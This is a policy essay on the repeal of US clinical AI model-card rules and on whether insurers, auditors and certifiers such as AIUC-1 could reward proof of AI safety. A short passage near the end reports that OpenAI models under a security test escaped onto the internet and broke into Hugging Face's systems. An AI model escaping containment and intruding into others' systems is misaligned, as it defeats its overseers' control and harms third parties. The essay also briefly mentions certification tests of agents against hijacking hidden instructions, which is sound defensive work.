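Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if treated early. A sepsis alert reads vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's record, calculates a risk score and warns staff when the score is high. The table shows what a card for such a tool could contain. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists the nine categories for HTI-1, and the entries are invented.

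| Category | Entry for an invented sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Details of the tool | The vendor developed and funded it; it gives a risk score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | Warn nurses that an adult inpatient may develop sepsis within six hours |
| Uses to avoid | Children, maternity wards, decisions to withhold antibiotics |
| Development inputs | 400,000 stays at three city teaching hospitals; uses age and sex, but not race |
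| Fairness process | The vendor compared missed cases by sex and race |
| External validation | None |
| Performance | Catches 60% of sepsis cases; raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients |
| Maintenance | The vendor checks accuracy once a year |
| Update schedule | New version every two years |

Suppose a small rural hospital is considering this tool. At the teaching hospitals, 50 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The tool would warn about 30 of them and raise 95 false alarms, so about one alert in four would be right. If only 10 of every 1,000 patients at the rural hospital develop sepsis, the tool would catch six and raise 99 false alarms, so about one alert in 18 would be right. Nurses who get about 17 false alarms for each correct alert may start to ignore the alerts. The hospital can do this calculation before buying the tool only if it has the performance figures.

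The entry under external validation also matters. *SMART* (Lohachab, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of health record software. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would earn 0.5. An independent validation found an AUC of 0.63, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half what Epic had reported.

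That comparison was made before HTI-1, so it cannot show whether the cards worked, but it does show that a disclosure duty is limited without an outside check. Epic could have filled in every field honestly, with its own figure of 0.76 to 0.83, and a hospital would still have expected too much of the tool. If the external validation field had read "none", the hospital would at least have known to test the tool on its own patients first.

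### What HTI-5 removes

The Federal Register (2025) published the proposed rule, HTI-5, on 29 December 2025. According to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the agency wanted to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one that contained the model cards. It said the affected criteria were well established in the market, duplicated other rules or hindered innovation.

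*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) adds that the agency postponed its decisions on information blocking, a separate set of rules about sharing patient data. ONC thus abandoned 20 of its 34 planned removals but still removed the model card requirement in full.

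Vendors no longer have to display the attributes or keep them up to date. Certification also no longer requires them to manage the tools' risks, including by watching for drift. Drift is a loss of accuracy when patients, equipment or treatments change after training. HTI-5 therefore affects what evidence vendors produce as well as what they disclose.

### The agency's reasons and the cost

In its proposal, ONC said that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful, and it cited the White House's AI deregulation policy (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues more generally that fewer requirements will help new vendors enter the market, give hospitals more choice and leave developers more time for their customers' needs.

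Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the removal, attributes three more specific reasons to the agency: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The essay gives no figure for how often clinicians opened a card.

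ONC puts the savings at $108.1 million a year. The widely reported total of $1.55 billion is the present value of those savings in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. Both figures cover all the criteria that the rule removes or revises, so they overstate the cost of the cards. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that the larger package first proposed would save developers 1.4 million hours in the first year, or 4,000 hours each on average, which implies about 350 developers. If they share the final savings of $108.1 million equally, each saves about $309,000 a year.

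That is a large sum for a company with 20 employees and a trivial one for the biggest vendors, which supports the agency's point about new entrants. But some of the work will move to hospitals. Suppose a vendor needs 100 hours to write a card that all 200 of its customers can use. If each customer instead spends five hours asking for the same facts and checking the answers, together they spend 1,000 hours. If only half of them do this, they still spend 500 hours, and the other half have no evidence.

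### The public comments

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. But commenters are not a representative sample, and people who had never used a card had little reason to write. These comments are better evidence that the cards had some committed users than that most hospitals valued them.

The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a February 2026 letter. It argued that they can reveal a risk of biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by showing which patients the training data reflect. The comparison supports the case against removal, because a vendor whose tool performs poorly on older patients has a reason to omit that result, just as the makers of the fattiest salad dressings had a reason to omit nutrition labels.

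The EHR Association (2026), which represents record software vendors, welcomed the final rule on the day of its release. Its statement also praises ONC for abandoning some proposals that had worried the association, so vendors evidently did not want every requirement removed. The statement does not mention the cards, so it is unclear whether vendors objected to them.

### Who the reader is

Much of the dispute is about who was supposed to read the cards. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has no time to study the training data, and she could not switch vendors if she did. Nonalgorithmic agrees with ONC that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but argues, like some commenters, that the real readers are the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams.

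If that is right, the rate at which clinicians open the cards is a poor measure of the cards' value. Suppose a committee of ten chooses the AI tools for a hospital with 2,000 clinicians. If only the committee reads the cards, 99.5% of the clinicians never open one, but what the committee learns can affect every patient. Unraveling depends on readers like the committee members, who can reject a tool whose card is missing or poor.

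Some evidence suggests that such committees used the cards. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a guide for academic medical centers, makes the 31 attributes a required item when a center considers a new clinical AI tool. It reports that HTI-1 also led several major centers to adopt the model card for their own AI programs, and it advises hospitals to document tools they build themselves. A format that hospitals have written into their own checklists is more likely to survive the repeal, as the shared questionnaire for conflict minerals did.

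The argument about committees also supports keeping the mandate. A hospital with a purchasing team and lawyers can demand the same information by contract, so it needs the mandate least. A practice with three doctors has no committee, probably uses whatever tools come with its record software, and has little bargaining power with the vendor. HTI-1 gave that practice the same model card as the largest hospitals.

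ONC's complaint about the bedside thus supports redesigning the card more than abolishing it. HTI-1 made vendors build the facts into the software that clinicians use. A cheaper rule could have required one standard file per tool, sent to the hospital with each new version. The Regulatory Review similarly proposes machine-readable attributes as one part of continuous monitoring. A hospital's software could then compare the cards of 50 tools and flag those without external validation.

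### How good the cards were

No published study seems to have measured how many of the 31 fields vendors filled in, or whether hospitals with better cards chose better tools. So after nearly two years of the mandate, neither side has much evidence of its effects. ONC fairly points out that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical utility, but a lack of studies is weak evidence that they were useless.

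ONC did not finalize a proposed requirement that software clearly indicate when attributes from other companies are unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. This gap probably made the cards less informative. A hospital that saw no validation result for another company's tool might not have known whether that company had run no validation, withheld a bad result or never sent the information. As in Dye's model, companies with bad results benefit from that doubt. A visible entry of "not supplied" would have taken almost no effort and given the hospital a reason to ask.

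Hospitals seem to need better evidence about AI tools than they have had. Lohachab and colleagues cite a survey of 43 American health systems in which only 38% of those using AI to sort patients by clinical risk reported a high degree of success. They infer that institutions need better ways to assess a tool before committing to it. The low figure could have other causes, such as staff ignoring alerts or a lack of beds for the patients the tool identifies.

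### What may replace the mandate

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. This is easier than it sounds, because the repeal removes the duty but leaves the list available to anyone. If many hospitals copy the same list, a vendor can still answer all of them with one document. But if each hospital writes its own, the answers will be harder to compare, and small vendors could face more paperwork than they did under HTI-1.

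Voluntary cards could serve as the common document. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, offers one. Lohachab and colleagues designed another, SMART, which separates the performance a developer claims from the performance found in an evaluation. They found no structured fields for both in the templates from Google, Hugging Face and IBM. In their sample card, for a tool that predicts flare-ups of a lung disease, the claimed AUC is 0.78 and the evaluated results are listed as pending, so a buyer can see that the figure is only the developer's claim.

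SMART also records a digital fingerprint of each card on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. If a vendor rewrites the card after a patient comes to harm, the fingerprint no longer matches. This makes changes detectable, but it doesn't ensure that the original figures were accurate. So far the researchers have tested the design with sample cards and simulated reviews, so it is not yet known whether vendors would fill one in without a mandate.

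Device regulation could go further than any card, because the FDA can keep a product off the market. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in record software fall outside the agency's review. The FDA is still collecting views on generative AI. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reports that the agency published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" in August. The Regulatory Review warns that removing the cards leaves generative tools in a regulatory blind spot while they are spreading fastest. The nondiscrimination rule gives a hospital reason to ask how a tool treats different groups, but much less reason to ask how often the vendor updates it.

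Hospitals can also monitor the tools after buying them, which produces evidence that a card written before the sale could not contain. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The essay adds that the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. According to the essay, a card would reveal such facts. That seems optimistic, because HTI-1's funding field covers who paid for a tool's development, so a vendor could complete it without explaining how it makes money.

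### How to measure the result in 2027

Vendors will most likely leave existing cards in place at first, because they gain nothing by deleting them and updating them takes work. A card from 2025 may then remain in the software after the vendor has replaced the model it describes, like the old hygiene stickers in English restaurant windows. The number of cards would change little, so the better measure is the share of tools whose card describes the version in use.

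| What to measure | Result that favors the optimists | Result that favors the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tools with a current card, by vendor size | Steady among small vendors as well as large ones | Falls, particularly among small vendors |
| Share of tools launched in 2027 that have a card | About the same as for tools launched in 2025 | Much lower |
| Entries on known risks and external validation | As complete as before | Blank more often, while the flattering entries remain |
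| Validation by someone other than the vendor | As common as before, or more | Rarer |
| Contracts that require the attributes, by hospital size | Common among small hospitals too | Limited to large hospital systems |
| Hospitals' choices between similar tools | Tools with current cards sell more or at higher prices | Cards make no difference |

The last row matters most for judging whether model cards help vendors stand out and earn money, because only hospitals' choices can show that. Vendors could keep publishing the cards for years out of habit or because they expect a later government to restore the requirement.

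A modest sample would be enough to detect a large change. Suppose researchers check 100 tools from small vendors before the repeal and another 100 a year later, and the share with a current card falls from 90% to 75%. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. A fall from 90% to 85% could easily be chance, and researchers would need to check several hundred more tools in each year to detect it reliably.

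Model cards from late 2025 are a better baseline than those from December 2026, if hospitals have kept copies. Vendors have known since 29 December 2025, about halfway through the duty's term, that ONC wanted to remove it, and some may have stopped updating their cards in 2026. A comparison of December 2026 with December 2027 would then miss the first part of the decline.

Hospitals will have to supply much of this data, because vendors show the cards to users inside the software. A group of large and small hospitals could export every card and record the model version before 28 December, then do the same at the end of 2027.

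## Who pays for proof: buyers, insurers and certifiers

From 28 December, hospitals that want the information on a model card will have to negotiate for it, as buyers of other AI products already do. Whether buyers could replace a mandate depends on how much they will pay for proof of safety. There is more evidence about what people say they would pay than about what they have paid.

### What people say they would pay

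Researchers can estimate the value of a feature with a discrete choice experiment. People choose repeatedly between products that differ in several ways, and their choices show how much each difference matters. If price is one of the differences, researchers can calculate the premium people would pay for a feature. For example, if an independent audit adds 0.6 to a product's appeal and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.1, the audit is worth $6 a month. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies the method to ethical principles in AI systems. No published experiment seems to have used it to price a safety audit of an AI product.

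The closest available evidence is about privacy. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalized AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalized service bid more than the label was worth to them. This supports the optimists, but a real certificate can't rule out leaks, so it is worth less. If a leak has a 10% chance of happening and costs the user $50, a perfect guarantee is worth $5, while a certificate that only halves the chance is worth $2.50.

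Trust may bring in customers without raising the amount each will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI help with various parts of life. The median was $8.99 a month for professional support and $2 for mental health support. With each unit of trust in AI, the odds that someone would pay any monthly fee were 52% higher, but trust did not significantly affect the amount. If half the people in one group would pay, about 60% would in a group that trusts AI one unit more. The study measured general trust in AI, which a certificate may not change much.

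*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested labels more directly, with 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. They eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the AI worked. People who are willing to use a labeled product may not be willing to pay extra for it.

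### What business customers accept

In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people who choose insurance for companies in six countries. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and more than two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These buyers want compensation, and a company that expects compensation may care less about testing. Their demand would lead to more proof of safety only if insurers asked for it.

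The contracts businesses sign are less encouraging. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. Under such a limit, a company that pays $120,000 a year and loses $5 million through a model's error could recover at most 2.4% of its loss. These contracts also typically include no warranty of performance, although most buyers lack full evidence of quality and Grossman expected sellers to offer warranties where buyers cannot verify it.

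Even large customers often accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other vendors, because only a handful of companies sell frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have made one concession, which is to cover a customer's costs if someone sues the customer for infringing intellectual property. They do not cover claims of bodily injury, defamation or employment discrimination, which customers can also face. If customers with this much at stake cannot get developers to share those risks, many will also struggle to get test results that a developer prefers to keep private.

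There seems to be no comparable survey of government buyers. The US federal government, which could demand more than most customers, stopped requiring security attestations from its software vendors in January 2026.

### What the certificates cover

A vendor that wants to offer proof can buy a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. KPMG (2025) describes these systems as the policies, processes and controls an organization uses to govern its AI. An auditor might check whether the company has made someone responsible for assessing risks. ISO (2025) has also published requirements for the firms that issue the certificates. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so a company can hold one and still sell a model that does badly on a hazard test.

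AIUC-1 covers a product as well. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, developed it for AI agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies in its registry, testers attack the agent every quarter, and the certificate also covers the company's safety practices. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the tests are modeled on real failures, such as invented answers and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Schellman, which earns money auditing companies against both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, says AIUC-1 adds technical tests to ISO/IEC 42001's focus on managing risk.

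Neither certificate seems to have a published total. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts certificates for 16 management standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. It found 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. Many businesses will evidently pay for a certificate that concerns the safety of their customers' data, although some do so because a contract or regulator requires it.

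AIUC-1 is newer, and the public evidence consists mostly of individual announcements. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports one from May 2026, covering Fieldguide's AI agents, which help accountants with audits. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, names five other auditors, including BDO and Grant Thornton. Accounting firms presumably expect demand to grow, but their investment does not show that certified vendors earn more.

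AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. A lenient standard would attract more vendors, but AIUC's founders argue that selling insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it loses money when a certified agent causes damage. That is a good answer for the losses AIUC insures, but the insurance gives it no reason to test for harms its policies exclude.

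### Who hires the auditor

Under both certificates, the audited company is the auditor's customer. A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can distort the results. Since 1996, a court order has required plants there that are likely to pollute heavily to undergo an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

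The trial covered 473 plants, and about half kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other plants and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

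To compare the two systems, the researchers also had readings repeated at some plants that had chosen their own auditor. The table combines their estimates for all pollutants.

| Arrangement | Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | Readings within the legal limit, according to the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor and a central fund paid | 67% | 62% |

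The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported figures just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the readings from rechecks.

Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the plant was not their customer, so the difference did not come from more honest firms joining the trial. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut the most.

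Honest audits also cost more. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than taking and analyzing the samples would usually have cost. A plant that only wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for real measurements. AI vendors that want a certificate only for their website have the same incentive.

Audits were legally required throughout the pollution-audit trial by Duflo and colleagues, which shows that a mandate can produce many reports but little accurate information. Illinois forbids developers to tie an auditor's fee to the findings, but this may not be enough if a developer can replace a strict auditor the next year. The trial gives even less reason to rely on voluntary audits instead. The better system needed an authority that could assign auditors, and the plants probably cut pollution because the regulator could punish them. The researchers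 made several changes to the audit system at once, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. METR's critical review of Anthropic shows that an invited evaluator can be frank, but auditors who compete for paying clients face more pressure to please them.

### How an insurer could reward proof

An insurer has a stronger reason than an auditor to find out how safe a company is, because the insurer pays for the damage. Suppose half the companies that use AI agents are careful and the other half are careless. The careful ones are expected to cause $10,000 each in losses a year, and the careless ones $30,000 each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge every company $20,000 to break even. If careful companies will pay at most $15,000, they go without insurance, and the premium for the rest rises to $30,000.

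Now suppose a careful company can prove its quality with a test that costs $4,000. The insurer can then charge it $10,000. The company pays $14,000 in total, so it buys both the test and the insurance. The insurer could also refuse to cover anyone without a test. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist said that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified.

This could also help buyers who cannot judge the evidence themselves. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse suppliers that cannot show they are insured. A three-doctor practice cannot evaluate a vendor's test results, but it can ask for an insurance certificate. If the insurer has studied the tests, the practice benefits from the insurer's expertise without bargaining for the results.

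Fire insurance is the classic example. Insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most American state and local governments have since adopted model safety codes from private bodies like it.

### AI exclusions since 2025

So far, most insurers have instead moved toward excluding AI. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (which includes libel) from general liability policies. Another removes only advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work.

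The broadest exclusion applies to any claim that arises out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer may refuse to pay. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

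Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, counted 4,078 filings of such exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes. There had been none in mid-2025. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and Insurance Journal reported in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply the new forms.

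A blanket AI exclusion removes the reward for proof, since a company that has tested its AI agent is refused cover just like one that has not. Older policies that never mention AI don't reward proof either. They may cover an AI accident, but the insurer set the premium without asking about AI. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in this because they earn money by arranging cover, but insurers can only reward proof if they distinguish between uses of AI.

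### Policies tied to a test

A few specialist insurers make this distinction. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes some of them, and CSIS describes further terms.

| Insurance | Proof involved | What it covers | Maximum per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An agreed accuracy or error rate | Performance below the agreed level | – |
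| Armilla | Ongoing assessments of the model's quality | Poor performance, invented answers, regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | AIUC-1 certificate | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |

Munich Re's policy works like a warranty backed by an insurer. If a vendor promises that its software reads 95% of invoices correctly and the rate falls to 91%, the policy pays. The vendor has to measure its software's accuracy to get the policy, so this proof can exist without a mandate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its AIUC-1 certificate allowed insurers to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time. This is the clearest case of a company gaining commercially from a safety evaluation.

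The market for AI-specific insurance is still small. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought an AI-specific policy. Her company wants to sell underwriters the evidence to price AI risks, so she has reason to stress the gap, but none of the other evidence contradicts her.

Cyber insurance suggests that growth alone would not be enough. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, discussed by CSIS, that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had done little to improve their customers' security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. CSIS blames the lack of tools for checking what customers said about their security. Competition probably contributed too, because an insurer that asks hard questions can lose customers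 to one that does not, just as a strict auditor in Gujarat could lose clients.

Policy limits weaken the incentive further. Suppose a $400,000 test would lead a developer to fix a flaw, cutting the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The expected harm falls by $450,000 a year, so the test is worthwhile for society. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million saves only $4,500 a year on average, so it will not reduce the premium by more than that. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement.

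A fault in one model can also affect thousands of customers at once. An insurer can cover a few large claims from other policyholders' premiums, but not if most of its policyholders claim together. Insurers therefore have good reason to keep coverage limits low, particularly for frontier developers.

### Harms inside and outside the contract

Willingness to pay for proof depends mostly on who suffers the harm. The last column in the table is a judgment based on the evidence above.

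| Harm | Who bears most of it | Who would pay for proof | Likely supply without a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a customer's data | The customer | Customers and their insurers | Good |
| Errors in the customer's own work | The customer | Customers and performance insurers | Good where errors are easy to measure |
| Unfair decisions about job applicants | The applicants | Employers, if they fear lawsuits | Patchy |
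| Fraud or hacking with the model's help | Outsiders | Few customers | Poor |
| Catastrophic accident | The public | Insurers, up to the policy limit | Poor |

The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after criminals used AI to imitate its executives. A test showing that an AI system refuses to imitate real people could have protected Arup, but the criminals did not want to buy such a system.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. A paying customer can at least threaten to leave if a developer withholds an audit trail, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little leverage.

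Without a mandate, developers would therefore probably offer more evidence about privacy, reliability and resistance to hijacking, which customers and specialist insurers want, and less about misuse and catastrophic risk. This matches the earlier finding that developers publish capability results far more often than risk results. A rise in the number of certificates could hide this shift, because certifying that a billing agent is reliable provides little evidence about whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power grid.

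### Licensed private verifiers

CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organizations and speed up work on standards for them to check. Verifiers could look inside a developer's systems and give insurers the information they need to set premiums. One examination could serve many companies, as a smelter audit does. A private body can update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

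A license allows a verifier to sell its services but gives developers no reason to buy them. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that effective systems have combined legal oversight with industry expertise and independent bodies. The organization supports industry self-regulation, which makes its argument for legal oversight somewhat more credible. The paper also notes that the June 2026 executive order on AI includes no safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies that follow an approved process.

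The history of insurance supports this reply. The law created much of the demand for insurance in the examples CSIS uses to present insurers as private regulators. Every American state except New Hampshire came to require car insurance, and oil tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major terminals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance, on the model of nuclear power. Insurers would then have to examine developers before covering them, though the low limits on AI insurance policies suggest that governments would have to pay for part of the largest losses.

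A safe harbor could create demand for verification without directly requiring developers to test. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $3 million a year and the law halves the liability of verified developers, verification saves it $1.5 million. The developer would therefore buy verification if it costs $1 million. If Congress barred the same lawsuits when it overrode state AI laws, the developer would have no legal reason to pay for verification.

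Safe harbors would reduce the damages that people harmed by a verified model could recover, and they would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier. A licensing authority could counter that incentive by assigning the verifiers, setting their fees and rechecking some of their tests, as in the Gujarat trial.
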